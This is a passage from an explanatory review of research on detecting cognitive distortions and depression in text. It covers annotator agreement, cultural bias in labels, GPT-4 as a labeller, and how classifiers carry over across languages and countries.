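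This is a better source for a clinical tool, but the dataset is small, and the researchers picked the thoughts by hand to cover many topics, so the proportions are weak evidence of what visitors usually write. The labels are also indirect. Fifteen mental-health practitioners and graduate students wrote two healthier versions of each thought and marked which distortions each version addressed, so a distortion that neither version addressed could go unlabelled. Sage and colleagues report the dataset's size as 600, which is the number of rewritten versions.

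For several other datasets, the known demographic facts are shared by all the writers. The writers of MH-C and MH-D are college students, those of KoACD's original posts are Korean adolescents, and the Dutch posts come from a forum for young people. These facts help a researcher judge whether a dataset suits a target population, but comparing errors between, say, men and women within it requires a record of each writer's group. The survey's tables have no column for writers' demographics. Sage and colleagues recommend that every new dataset come with a datasheet that gives its origin, annotation procedure, size, list of distortions, unit of analysis and licence. Adding the writers' age, gender and country would make later subgroup audits much easier.

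### The unknown origin of TherapistQA

Nobody who works with TherapistQA seems to know where its questions came from. *Detecting Cognitive Distortions from Patient-Therapist Interactions* (Shreevastava and Foltz, 2021) took them from Kaggle, a website where users share datasets, and describes them as anonymised questions from patients, answered by licensed therapists. Annotators labelled 3,000 questions for the paper and found no distortion in 39.2%. The version that later researchers use has about 2,530 questions.

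When Sharma and colleagues used the dataset in 2025, they could not verify its source or who had written the answers. Sage and colleagues also searched and found no public information about the original platform or how the questions were collected. They do not blame Shreevastava and Foltz, who documented their own labelling carefully but relied on the Kaggle page for information about the data.

For a study of the questions alone, who wrote and selected them matters much more than whether the people answering were licensed. If the questions came from an advice column, for example, an editor may have chosen the most interesting letters and shortened them. Questions from a clinic's website may be closer to what a therapist would see. Without knowing the source, a researcher cannot say which population the dataset represents or whether the writers agreed to this use.

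Some questions contain clues about the writer. One begins "From a young woman in Bangladesh" and describes four years in a physically and mentally abusive marriage. In the passage that Sharma and colleagues print, she writes that she is always being told she is good for nothing. Her question is labelled as overgeneralisation, although most of the passage reports what other people have done and said to her. Sharma and colleagues found that many entries describe events or emotions without stating a thought, and note that a therapist would normally ask more before naming a distortion.

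Later papers sometimes make TherapistQA sound more authoritative than its origin justifies. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (2025) describes it as "expert-annotated" text from patient–therapist logs, whereas Sage and colleagues class its annotators as non-experts. A reader who knows the dataset only from such a paper could easily mistake it for clinical data. The survey links seven studies of distortion types to TherapistQA, so anything unusual in how its questions were selected may affect a good part of the field's results.

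### Synthetic thoughts

Researchers can fill gaps in these datasets with language models, which can generate hundreds of examples of a given distortion in a given situation within minutes, without using private text. According to Sage and colleagues, one team used GPT-4 to produce 2,000 English texts divided evenly among ten types of distortion. The team also combined these texts with TherapistQA to release a dataset of 4,530 texts. Part of the combined dataset is therefore of unknown origin, as TherapistQA is, and good results on both TherapistQA and the combined dataset are not independent. Researchers still use these datasets, for example in *Interpretable Recognition of Cognitive Distortions in Natural Language Texts* (2025).

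Language models tend to write very clear examples of distortions. Maddela and colleagues had nine raters judge each thought from several models and from crowdworkers. GPT-3.5's thoughts were more likely than the crowdworkers' to show the requested distortion, according to most raters. Clear examples are useful for teaching people what a distortion looks like, which was the researchers' purpose, but in training data they could strengthen commissioned text's existing bias towards obvious cases. Sage and colleagues report that GPT-4's texts generalised poorly to the messier language of real users.

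*KoACD* (Kim and Kim, 2025) combines collected and generated text. The collected text comes from posts by Korean adolescents on NAVER Knowledge iN, a question-and-answer site. Several language models labeled the distortion in each text through a negotiation procedure. The models also generated new text using "cognitive clarification", which is meant to make the text clearer, and "cognitive balancing", which is meant to represent the different distortions more evenly.

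CrowdDist also differs from the student journals in having clearer text and a more even mix of types. Here the researchers pursue both deliberately, and both have benefits. A classifier, for example, needs enough examples of rare types to learn them. But making a teenager's vague or rambling post clearer may remove the features that make it hard to classify. In Kim and Kim's evaluation, the language models recognised distortions with explicit markers but did worse than human evaluators when the answer depended on context. Labels from these models are therefore likely to be least reliable for the posts that need the most careful reading.

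A later check gives some support to KoACD's labels. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning* drew 500 texts for each of the ten types and had pairs of experts review the labels. Removing the texts on which the experts disagreed left 4,510 of the 5,000, or 90%. This is high for such a subjective task, but the experts were reviewing existing labels, and people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. The experts also did not assess whether the texts resemble what Korean teenagers write.

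A generated text also has no author with an age, a gender or a diagnosis. A researcher can prompt a model to write as a 70-year-old widower, as others do to create simulated patients, but the result reflects what the model has learned about such men. To check whether it resembles their writing, the researcher would still have to collect texts from real widowers.

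## Who decides that a thought is distorted?

No test can show whether a single sentence is distorted, so somebody has to judge it. In commissioned datasets, the writers make this judgement before they write the text. *Automated detection and classification of cognitive distortions* (Zakreva-Prykolota, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish dataset for which clinical psychologists wrote 1,509 pairs of a distorted thought and an alternative to it. The labels therefore record what those psychologists think a distortion looks like. When the text is collected instead, annotators have to judge somebody else's thought, and they often disagree.

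### How often annotators agree

Shreevastava and Foltz had two annotators label about 730 of the 3,000 TherapistQA questions. The two chose the same main label for only 33.7% of them. Counting matches with the optional second label raised this to about 40%. They agreed 61% of the time on the simpler question of whether a text contained any distortion.

The 61% agreement on detection and 33.7% agreement on the main label are raw percentages, which include agreement by chance. Suppose both annotators called 39.2% of the questions undistorted, as in the full dataset, and spread the rest evenly over the ten types of distortion. They would then agree by chance on 52% of the detection decisions and 19% of the main labels. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.18 in both cases. Most of the difference between the two percentages therefore comes from detection having fewer labels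 to choose from.

The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled on one label for each question. Only one annotator labeled each question in the other three quarters, and a second would probably have disagreed about as often.

Annotators with clinical training and a detailed guide agree more. Tauscher, Lybarger and colleagues (*Automated Detection of Cognitive Distortions in Text Exchanges*, 2022) studied messages that people with serious mental illness had sent to their therapists. A licensed counsellor and a colleague with a master's degree in psychology practised on three patients' messages, discussed their differences and refined the definitions. They then both labelled another 2,318 messages, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.51. The researchers also calculated this agreement as an F1 score, treating one annotator's labels as correct and scoring the other's against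 them, so they could compare it with the score of BERT, a language model they had trained further on the labelled messages.

| Label | F1 between annotators | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Any distortion | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Jumping to conclusions | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Catastrophising | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Overgeneralising | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Should statements (rigid rules about how one ought to behave) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
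| Mental filtering | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The two columns do not cover exactly the same messages, because both annotators labelled the messages of only nine patients, while the classifier's scores come from all 39.

### Is agreement a ceiling?

Sage and colleagues take the scores of 0.63 and 0.62 as a sign that models may be approaching a limit set by the quality of the labels. On this view, if two trained people can predict each other's labels only this well, a program has nothing more reliable to learn from, so a better model would not help much without better labels.

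The limit is not strict, however. Suppose two annotators each give the better answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time and otherwise err at random. They agree on 68% of texts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Their random errors largely cancel out in training, so a program can learn to give the better answer every time, and it then agrees with each annotator on 80% of texts. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found the same effect in simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. The simulated annotators reached an F1 of 0.58 against each other, while a model trained on the annotators' labels reached 0.67 against them.

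This has also happened with distortion classifiers. Lybarger and colleagues used a nearly identical collection of the patients' messages, on which the annotators' F1 was 0.65. Their classifier scored 0.68 from single messages and 0.73 when it also received the preceding ones. Part of this gain may have come from including messages from every patient in both the training and test data. If most patients had only one annotator each, as in the study by Tauscher and colleagues, the classifier could have learned how strict each patient's annotator was.

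An F1 of 0.62 against an annotator's labels therefore means that the program predicts those labels about as well as a second trained annotator would. The score does not measure how often the program or the second annotator is right about the patient, since both annotators may misread the same kind of sentence.

### Competing lists

Some disagreement comes from the lists of distortion types that researchers give their annotators. Shickel and colleagues cite lists of five to 50 types. Sage and colleagues found that research teams split, merge and rename types, sometimes without explaining why. For example, some teams treat magnification and catastrophising as the same type, while others separate them.

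Long lists of distortion types create disagreements that short ones avoid. "He hasn't called, so it's over between us" might be mind reading, if the writer is guessing at his feelings, or fortune telling, if she is predicting the end of the relationship. Annotators who have only the broader type "jumping to conclusions" can agree on it without deciding which she meant. Tauscher and colleagues used the broader type, and their annotators agreed on it more than on the other four types. This result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, since the types also differ in other ways.

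The list of distortions that annotators use can also affect whether they count a text as distorted at all. Shickel and colleagues include the fallacy of fairness, which is not one of Burns's ten types. An annotator using their list might give that label to "It's unfair that they passed me over for promotion again", while an annotator using Burns's list might see a complaint that could well be justified.

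A catch-all category doesn't solve the problem. Lybarger and colleagues added one for distortions outside their list and messages too incoherent to classify, but annotators agreed on it at a rate close to chance (kappa = 0.01). Sage and colleagues recommend Burns's list as a default, which would make studies easier to compare, although annotators would still have to decide what each writer meant.

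### Removing the hard cases

Some researchers keep only the texts on which annotators agree. Sage and colleagues warn that this systematically removes borderline cases, which may be the most typical of real distorted thinking. Shickel and colleagues, who discarded passages without a majority label, acknowledge that they may have lost valuable information, especially about distortions that occur together.

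The filter also makes classifiers look more accurate than they will be in use, because the people who use them will still write borderline texts. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of clear texts and 60% of borderline ones, and 300 of 1,000 texts are borderline. Its accuracy is 81% on all the texts but 90% after the researchers remove the borderline ones.

If annotators disagree more about one group's texts, perhaps because they know less about that group's lives, filtering out texts they disagree on removes more of that group's data. The remaining labels can still be wrong, because two annotators who are both guessing between "distorted" and "undistorted" will agree about half the time.

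### "They are judging me"

The TherapistQA guidelines define mind reading as concluding that others are reacting negatively to you "without any basis in fact". *Detection and Positive Reconstruction of Cognitive Distortion sentences* (2024), which describes a Mandarin dataset, uses the same definition. To apply it to "They are judging me", an annotator needs to know whether people are in fact judging the writer, but can't tell from the sentence alone.

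Shreevastava and Foltz recognised this problem. They couldn't check what the writers said, and noted that a writer's account of a situation might itself be distorted, so they treated every question as a possible case of distortion. The Dutch project described in *Signs of Struggle* was more cautious. Its annotators were to label a post as distorted only if it clearly matched a listed type, and to rely only on what the text stated. This may make annotators more consistent, but they still can't distinguish a woman whose colleagues mock her from one whose colleagues like her if both write the same sentence.

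A therapist can ask a patient about a thought. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* explains that in cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT that deals with distorted thoughts, the two can list the evidence for and against it. An annotator has to name the distortion without being able to collect that evidence. Lybarger and colleagues give "My family thinks I have no talents" as an example of jumping to conclusions. Their annotators had read the whole conversation, but someone who saw only this sentence could not know whether the family had said so.

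The missing facts matter most for people whose negative beliefs about others are often true. According to the Academy of CBT, early CBT reflected a Western, individualistic worldview, and therapists did not usually consider discrimination as a possible cause of a client's problems. Psychiatric Times' *Validation of Minoritized Experiences* argues that therapy aimed only at changing thoughts can invalidate distress that racism justifies.

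Even therapists, who can ask clients questions, may misjudge whether a thought is distorted. *Disclosing racial trauma in psychological therapy*, a British interview study, includes a woman whose therapist disbelieved and minimised her accounts of racism, which she attributed to the therapist's limited understanding of it. An annotator with the same limited understanding has only a few sentences to judge from and no client who can object. For trauma therapy with African American patients, *Cultural Adaptations of Prolonged Exposure Therapy* advises clinicians to be comfortable discussing race when they discuss distortions.

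Family duty raises a different difficulty, because evidence cannot refute a statement like "I should look after my parents." Clinicians interviewed for *Clinician-Reported Person-Centered Culturally Responsive Practices for Youth with OCD and Anxiety* said that cognitive restructuring may rest on unstated assumptions about individualism and what counts as healthy functioning. When a writer accepts such a duty, an annotator who shares those assumptions may mistake it for a rigid rule that the writer would be better off without.

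Hays (2019), in *Culturally Responsive Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, describes a client whose parents criticise how she raises her children and were disappointed by her divorce. If she wrote "My parents think I'm a bad mother", an annotator might label it mind reading, even though she would nearly be repeating what they told her. If she wrote "I should have stayed married for my family's sake", the annotator might label it a "should" statement. Whether that label is right depends on how she holds the belief and what her family expects, and the sentence includes neither.

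Annotators look for more than the word "should". In TherapistQA, the questions labelled as should statements contain fewer auxiliary verbs, such as "should" and "must", than average. Shreevastava and Foltz give the example of a writer who feels that he is wasting his time while others his age are busy with jobs and life. An annotator has to infer the rule behind this feeling, presumably that people of a certain age ought to have a career. Annotators from places with different expectations about age and work might not infer the same rule.

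A therapist may have to work within a religious belief that she doesn't share. Such a belief can be normal in a child's culture and still lead the child to blame herself for abuse. *Identification, modification, and implementation of an evidence-based psychotherapy for children* describes counsellors in Zambia who treated traumatised children. Some of the children explained sexual abuse through witchcraft, with thoughts such as "I was abused because I am possessed". The counsellors first asked the family about its beliefs. They considered the child's thought unhelpful and worked on it without trying to change the belief system.

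In the version of CBT used by the psychologist Pamela Hays, whose client appears above, therapist and client consider whether a thought is helpful rather than whether it is rational or valid, according to the bookseller Woodslane's page for *Culturally Responsive Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy in Practice*. This suits therapy, where the client can say how a thought affects her. It would help an annotator little, because an annotator knows even less about a thought's effects than about its truth.

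Too much caution can also do harm. Iony Ezawa and Daniel Strunk found that therapists used cognitive methods less with Black patients than with White patients, and judged the methods less appropriate for them (PsyPost, *Therapists find it less appropriate to use cognitive change strategies*, 2022). If annotators were similarly reluctant to label Black patients' thoughts as distorted, they would miss real distortions, and so would a classifier trained on their labels. Research on treatment does not show how much caution is right. Mercado, Morales and Palomin point out in *Cognitive Restructuring With Latinx Individuals* (2023) that most studies of how well cognitive restructuring works had predominantly White participants.

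There is some evidence from hate speech that an annotator's background affects the labels. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compares the labels that people in different countries gave to the same 1,580 English posts. The countries' labels differed for 692 posts (44%), for reasons including sarcasm, swear words that are more offensive in some places than in others, and references that outsiders did not understand. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for cognitive distortions. Sage and colleagues think culture almost certainly shapes distortions, but the size of its effect on the labels is unknown.

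### Form or content?

One reply to the cultural objection is that a distortion lies in how a person reasons, not in what they believe. Beck's 1963 definitions support this. For example, he described arbitrary interpretation as drawing a conclusion without factual evidence or against the evidence. By this standard, belief in God, loyalty to one's parents and the belief that a colleague is racist are not distortions in themselves. Reasoning can also be distorted even when its conclusion is true, as when someone who is in fact being judged thinks, "I feel nervous, so they must be judging me."

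Shickel and colleagues apply a similar standard to the example of a friend who does not answer a message. "They must be ignoring me" is distorted because the writer can't know it for certain, while "maybe they are preoccupied" is not. The test is whether the writer is more certain than the evidence justifies, and it can be the same in every culture.

This definition seems better. It explains why the Zambian counsellors could leave a belief in witchcraft alone and still challenge a child's self-blame. It also works well when the reasoning is written out, as in "I feel worthless, so I must be a failure".

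But Beck's definition depends on evidence, and many people write down only their conclusion. A customer who writes "The guard thinks I'm here to steal" may have good reasons to believe it and see no need to list them. Defining distortion by its form answers the objection in principle, but annotators of short texts still have to guess the facts.

### How biased labels can pass a fairness test

Suppose two groups each write 1,000 texts, of which 200 are distorted and 800 are sound. The annotators recognise every distorted text, but they also label 5% of group A's sound texts and 20% of group B's as distorted. A classifier then learns to reproduce their labels perfectly.

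| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted texts, all labelled correctly | 200 | 200 |
| Sound texts wrongly labelled distorted | 40 | 160 |
| Total labelled distorted | 240 | 360 |
| **Scored against the labels** | | |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| F1 score | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Scored against the truth** | | |
| False negative rate | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
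| Precision | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| F1 score | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The classifier makes no errors in either group when measured against the labels, so it satisfies equalised odds. In reality, it wrongly flags group B's sound texts four times as often as group A's, and almost half of its flags for group B are false alarms. A researcher who trusted the labels might conclude that group B's thinking is more distorted, since 36% of its texts are labelled distorted, compared with 24% of group A's.

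Suppose a second classifier is right about every text. It would still appear to miss 40 of 240 cases in group A (17%) and 160 of 360 in group B (44%) when scored against the same labels. An auditor who used these labels to compare the groups would reject the accurate classifier as unfair to group B and approve the biased one.

Double labelling might not reveal the problem, because if both annotators misread the same 160 texts, their kappa would be perfect. Researchers would need other evidence to find the error, such as the writers' own accounts of what had happened to them.

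### Labels from GPT-4

Human annotators are slow and inconsistent, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace them. They had GPT-4 and a related model, GPT-4o, relabel the TherapistQA questions using two prompts and two randomness settings. Each combination of model, prompt and setting labelled every question five times. GPT-4 at the less random setting was the most consistent, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels) of 0.78 across its five runs. GPT-4o at the more random setting reached only 0.52 to 0.54. The researchers kept labels that appeared in at least four of the five runs and removed questions without one.

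They then trained the same classifier on the human labels and on GPT-4's. The table gives the classifier's weighted F1 scores, with chance-corrected scores in brackets.

| Task | Human labels | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.77 (0.52) | 0.84 (0.57) |
| Single dominant type | 0.38 (0.26) | 0.56 (0.44) |
| Multiple types | 0.31 (0.14) | 0.58 (0.35) |

The improvement is large for naming types of distortion, but the researchers scored each classifier against the same kind of labels it was trained on. The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels is therefore better at predicting those labels than the other is at predicting human labels. This would happen whenever GPT-4 labelled texts more consistently than people did, whether or not its criteria were good. A program that labelled every text containing "should" as distorted would give the same labels on every run, and a classifier could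 learn to reproduce them almost perfectly.

Running one model five times is also more like asking one person five times than asking five people. Sharma and colleagues print a question from a mother whose five-year-old daughter hears voices. With the prompt that asked for a dominant distortion, GPT-4 found personalisation (taking too much responsibility for events) in all five runs at both settings. GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its runs, so at least one of the models was consistently wrong.

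The researchers checked the labels using 101 questions on which GPT-4 and the human annotators had disagreed. Three experts, two practising clinicians and a psychology researcher, saw both labels without knowing the source of either. Their choices split almost evenly between the two sources. They also disagreed with one another (kappa of 0.20), and one of them rejected both labels for 45% of the questions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the check could neither confirm nor refute either set of labels. They describe consistency as a first step towards validity, which is reasonable because labels that change from run to run can't all be correct.

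The check also covered only questions on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed, so it could not find mistakes they shared. If GPT-4 had learned from its training text to treat reports of discrimination as mind reading, as some annotators may do, the two would have agreed and no expert would have seen those questions.

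## Does a classifier carry over to another language or culture?

Most texts labelled for cognitive distortions are in English, so a team working in another language has good reason to start from an English dataset. *Signs of Struggle* describes a Dutch project that did this to help the moderators of De Kindertelefoon, an organisation whose forums let people aged 8 to 18 ask anonymously for advice on topics such as bullying, sexuality and emotional problems. No comparable labelled data existed in Dutch, so the researchers trained distortion classifiers on TherapistQA, the English dataset of questions to therapists, and tested them on the young people's posts.

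### English letters and Dutch forum posts

The researchers used three test sets: English questions held back from training, the same questions translated into Dutch by Google Translate, and 450 labelled posts from the forum's section on emotional problems. They compared XLM-RoBERTa, a fairly small language model pre-trained on many languages, with the larger Llama 3.1. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

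| Classifier | English questions | Machine-translated Dutch | Dutch adolescents' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on English | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on English | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1, given only definitions and examples | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

XLM-RoBERTa performed almost the same with or without translation, but it did little better than chance on the adolescents' posts. The researchers conclude that register, the writing style typical of a setting and age group, is a bigger obstacle than language. In their example, an adult reflects on a lifetime of loneliness and on who she is now that her children need her less, while an adolescent mentions bad grades and having no friends to confide in, and asks for help without explaining much.

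However, besides differing in register, the forum posts come from another country, another kind of website and a younger group with different problems. The study had no posts by English-speaking adolescents or letters by Dutch adults, which would have helped to separate these influences. The age contrast is also imperfect, since one of the TherapistQA questions the researchers quote is from "a teen in the UK".

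The labelling rules changed too. The Dutch annotators followed a stricter rule than TherapistQA's and labelled 39% of the posts as distorted, compared with 63% of the English questions. XLM-RoBERTa's average results on the Dutch posts (accuracy 0.57, weighted precision 0.73, weighted F1 0.54) match those of a classifier that catches about 94% of the distorted posts but also flags about two-thirds of the others. A classifier that had learned the looser English rule would make errors of this kind. Part of the drop in performance may therefore come from the different instructions to annotators, and a higher threshold for flagging a post might have recovered some of it.

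The target labels are also weak evidence. A computer science student and a mental-health researcher both labelled the first 100 posts, with a kappa of 0.52 before they discussed their differences. One then labelled the other 350 alone. The score of 0.54 therefore mostly measures agreement with that person, and it varied considerably between rounds of testing (a standard deviation of 0.08).

### What a translated test set leaves out

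Machine translation changes only the words of a text. One TherapistQA letter begins "From Hawaii", and its Dutch translation is still a letter from Hawaii, about the same relationship and with the label that an English-reading annotator gave it. The score of 0.73 shows that XLM-RoBERTa can process translated Dutch, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a letter by a Dutch adult, who might worry about other things and express them in idioms that Google Translate would not produce from English.

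Translation can also introduce errors. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* tests this with eight depression and suicide-risk datasets in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The researchers translated each dataset into English and back, then tested the same language models on both versions. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its F1 fell by 0.07 on every dataset, for example from 0.87 to 0.80 on Russian posts about depression. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, lost 0.18 to 0.20. The writers and labels were the same in both versions, so translation alone caused these losses, although translating twice probably does more damage than translating once.

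The researchers report steeper losses for Spanish and Arabic than for Portuguese, and suggest that differences in grammar explain this. GPT-4o's identical losses do not fit that pattern. A translated test can overstate a classifier's performance by hiding cultural differences that would lower its score, or understate it by adding translation errors that a native text would not contain.

Text originally written in the target language avoids both problems. Distortion datasets exist in Arabic, Mandarin and Korean, but Sage and colleagues list none in Russian. The Russian posts in the translation experiment are about depression rather than distortions.

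Training and testing a classifier on Arabic tweets can show that the task is feasible in Arabic, but not whether a classifier trained on English would work on Arabic text. Scores in the two languages are also hard to compare, because a lower score in one could reflect differences in the labels, platform or writers. A sound comparison would need similar texts from each country and annotators who know the local culture but all follow the same guide.

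### Teaching a classifier to ignore the source

The Dutch team tried to close the gap without new labels by having Llama 3.1 rewrite the English questions in the style of a 14-year-old on De Kindertelefoon. XLM-RoBERTa trained on the rewritten questions scored only 0.49. The one example they print follows the English original almost sentence by sentence, so the model had mostly put an adult's memories into informal Dutch rather than making up the kind of problem a 14-year-old would post about.

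Adding labelled forum posts to the training data worked better. The most successful method was domain-confused contrastive learning, which is meant to stop a classifier from relying on signs of where a text came from. It works like this:

1. XLM-RoBERTa turns a text into a list of numbers, h, that represents its content and style.
2. A second program, the domain classifier, tries to tell from these numbers whether the text is an English adult's or a Dutch adolescent's.
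3. The method adds a small change, δ, to h and adjusts it so that the domain classifier makes mistakes. The result, h + δ, represents the same text with its origin disguised.
4. A contrastive penalty pulls h and h + δ together, while keeping them apart from the representations of other texts.
5. The distortion classifier learns the correct label from h. It also incurs a penalty if it gives a different answer for h + δ.

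Suppose the classifier has learned to treat any mention of a husband as a sign of distortion, because husbands come up in the adults' letters and most of those letters are distorted. Disguising the origin of a letter weakens that sign and changes the classifier's answer, which the last penalty discourages. Training combines the parts in a weighted sum:

L = L(classification) + 5 × L(consistency) + 0.03 × L(contrastive) + 0.001 × L(domain)

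The consistency term penalizes changed answers. In the domain part, δ is meant to increase the domain classifier's errors rather than reduce them. A shorter second stage of training then uses only the distortion labels.

This classifier scored 0.73 on the adolescents' posts, about the same as XLM-RoBERTa had scored in English. But much of the gain came from having labelled posts. Training only small added layers, called adapters, gave 0.56 with English data alone and 0.67 with the forum posts included. The new method scored 0.06 higher than that, a statistically significant improvement. A simpler classifier that also used counts of words in categories such as fear and family scored 0.69, which was not significantly lower than the new method's score.

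Despite its score of 0.73, the adapted classifier also has a serious weakness if a forum uses it to find young people in difficulty, because it misses many distorted posts. The researchers compared the classifiers' answers with the agreed labels on the posts that both annotators had read. In the 94 cases they break down, the adapted classifier missed 26 of 46 distorted posts and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 48. The word-category classifier missed 10 and wrongly flagged 14. Moderators who can tolerate some false alarms might well prefer the word-category classifier, despite its lower F1.

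Disguising a text's origin carries another risk, because the right label sometimes depends on the origin. A 40-year-old who writes "Nobody at home lets me decide anything" is probably exaggerating, but a 12-year-old may be giving a fair description. Discouraging the classifier from using signs of age makes it harder for it to treat the two differently.

### When the subject of the sentence is missing

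In depression classifiers, first-person pronouns are a clearer example of a cue that depends on language. Frequent use of "I" and "me" is one of the best-known signs of depression in English, which psychologists explain by depressed people's tendency to focus on themselves. But English grammar requires most sentences to have a subject. In pronoun-dropping languages such as Chinese and Korean, a writer can leave the subject out when the context makes it clear, so "I feel useless" can become "feel useless".

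Suppose an English and a Chinese writer each make ten statements about themselves, and the Chinese writer omits the subject in six. A program that counts pronouns finds ten in the English text and four in the Chinese one, although both writers are equally focused on themselves. With a cut-off of seven, it would flag only the English writer.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, tested many such cues on Weibo. They had 789 users fill in the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, and collected their posts from the month before. They counted words with the Chinese version of LIWC, a commercial dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories, and with four other Chinese dictionaries. Their best model did not include first-person singular pronouns. "I" was one of 30 categories that correlated with the questionnaire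 scores, but only words for psychological pain and words about space still did after a correction for the number of tests.

Lyu and colleagues offer two explanations: depressed people on Weibo often leave out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese writers sometimes use "I" to show empathy with the reader. Neither has much direct support in their data, and their best model accounted for only about 10% of the variation in depression scores. Adding dictionaries of moral, collectivist and suicide-related terms raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.26 to 0.33.

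A Korean study also found no link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025) analysed 304 recorded interviews with 92 patients who had bipolar disorder. Words about death and negative emotion did become more frequent as depression grew more severe. The researchers mention two possible reasons for the pronoun result: Korean speakers often drop pronouns, and every participant was already a patient.

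Their method makes the result hard to interpret, though. They had no Korean version of LIWC, so they machine-translated the interviews into English and counted the English words. Because English needs subjects, the translation program added many that the patients had never spoken. The pronoun counts include these additions, and nobody checked how accurate they were.

Some evidence does suggest that classifiers could carry over. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites a synthesis from several laboratories in which first-person pronouns were a consistent sign of depression in different communicative settings. But a sign that is consistent between settings may still vary between languages, and *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection* (2025) notes that the strength of the link also varies between demographic groups.

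Omitted subjects could also cause problems for distortion classifiers, although these studies did not test this. In a pronoun-dropping language, someone can write "always ruins everything" without stating the subject, and the reader has to work out whether it is a harsh self-judgement or a complaint about, say, a brother.

### Depression in seven countries, in English

Classifiers can fail across cultures even when everyone writes in the same language. Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, trained depression classifiers on two existing Twitter datasets with 327 and 1,520 depressed users. They tested the classifiers on 267 depressed users and 264 controls from seven countries, who tweeted mainly in English and whom they could locate from geotagged posts.

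To find depressed users, the researchers searched for phrases such as "I am depressed" and read the posts to remove jokes and passing moods, such as a football fan's despair after a defeat. Only 267 of the 1,556 candidates they reviewed were genuine disclosures. They then compared Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the "Global North") with India, Nigeria, the Philippines and South Africa (the "Global South"). The study's logistic regression model is a simple statistical model based on word frequencies, and MentalLongformer is a language model adapted to mental-health text.

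| Classifier | Training data | Recall, North | Recall, South | F1, North | F1, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Smaller dataset | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression | Larger dataset | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| MentalLongformer | Smaller dataset | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| MentalLongformer | Larger dataset | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Every classifier missed a larger share of depressed people in the South than in the North. The most sensitive one, in the last row, found 90% of those in the North and 48% in the South. But its recall and F1 imply that about 55% of its flags in the North were correct, compared with 67% in the South. If each region had roughly as many controls as depressed users, it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the northern controls and a quarter of the southern ones. With that balance, flagging every user in the North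 would have given an F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the classifier's 0.68.

This classifier therefore violates equalised odds, missing more cases in the South and raising more false alarms in the North. The two classifiers trained on the smaller dataset give better evidence that depression is harder to detect in the South. At least about three-quarters of their flags were correct in both regions, yet they found less than half as many of the southern cases as of the northern ones.

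The figures for single countries are much less certain. The most sensitive classifier found 5 of the 15 depressed Nigerians, so its true recall could plausibly be from about 12% to 62%. Ali and colleagues report that all their models struggled with users from Nigeria and India, but this classifier had an F1 of 0.70 for India and 0.64 for the United States. Logistic regression trained on the smaller dataset found only 10% of the depressed Indian users. The ranking of countries depends heavily on the classifier, and the differences within each of the two groups were not statistically significant.

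Some of the missed users switched between languages. One Filipino user wrote in English about feeling worthless and "dead inside", then continued in Tagalog. Twitter's language detector had classified such posts as English, so they were not filtered out. The researchers found no similar mixing in the three northern countries.

The test set probably makes detection look easier than it is, since it includes only people who announced their depression in English, in phrases the researchers chose beforehand. Other teams may not be able to repeat the test soon. According to GroupLens' undated page *Twitter Cross-Cultural Depression Dataset 2024*, the researchers were still working with their university on an ethical way to release the data.

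### Different symptoms, different openness or different words?

A classifier could miss a depressed woman in Manila for three reasons. She might have headaches and exhaustion rather than the sadness that people in the training data felt. She might feel just as sad but post only about her job. Or she might write openly about her sadness in words the classifier has not learned. All three produce a false negative, but they call for different remedies.

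Clinical research offers some evidence that symptoms differ between cultures. *Cross-Cultural Differences in the Use of Online Mental Health Support Forums* (Pendse, Niederhoffer and Sharma, 2019) cites studies in which people in India, Malaysia and the Philippines described distress mainly in physical terms. But what people report depends on how they are asked. *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (Loveys, Torrez and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2008 study of Chinese people with depression, who tended to mention physical symptoms in answer to an open question. When interviewers asked about specific symptoms, more of them reported psychological ones such as low mood. Some of the apparent difference in symptoms was therefore a difference in what people chose to mention, and a social-media post is much more like an answer to an open question.

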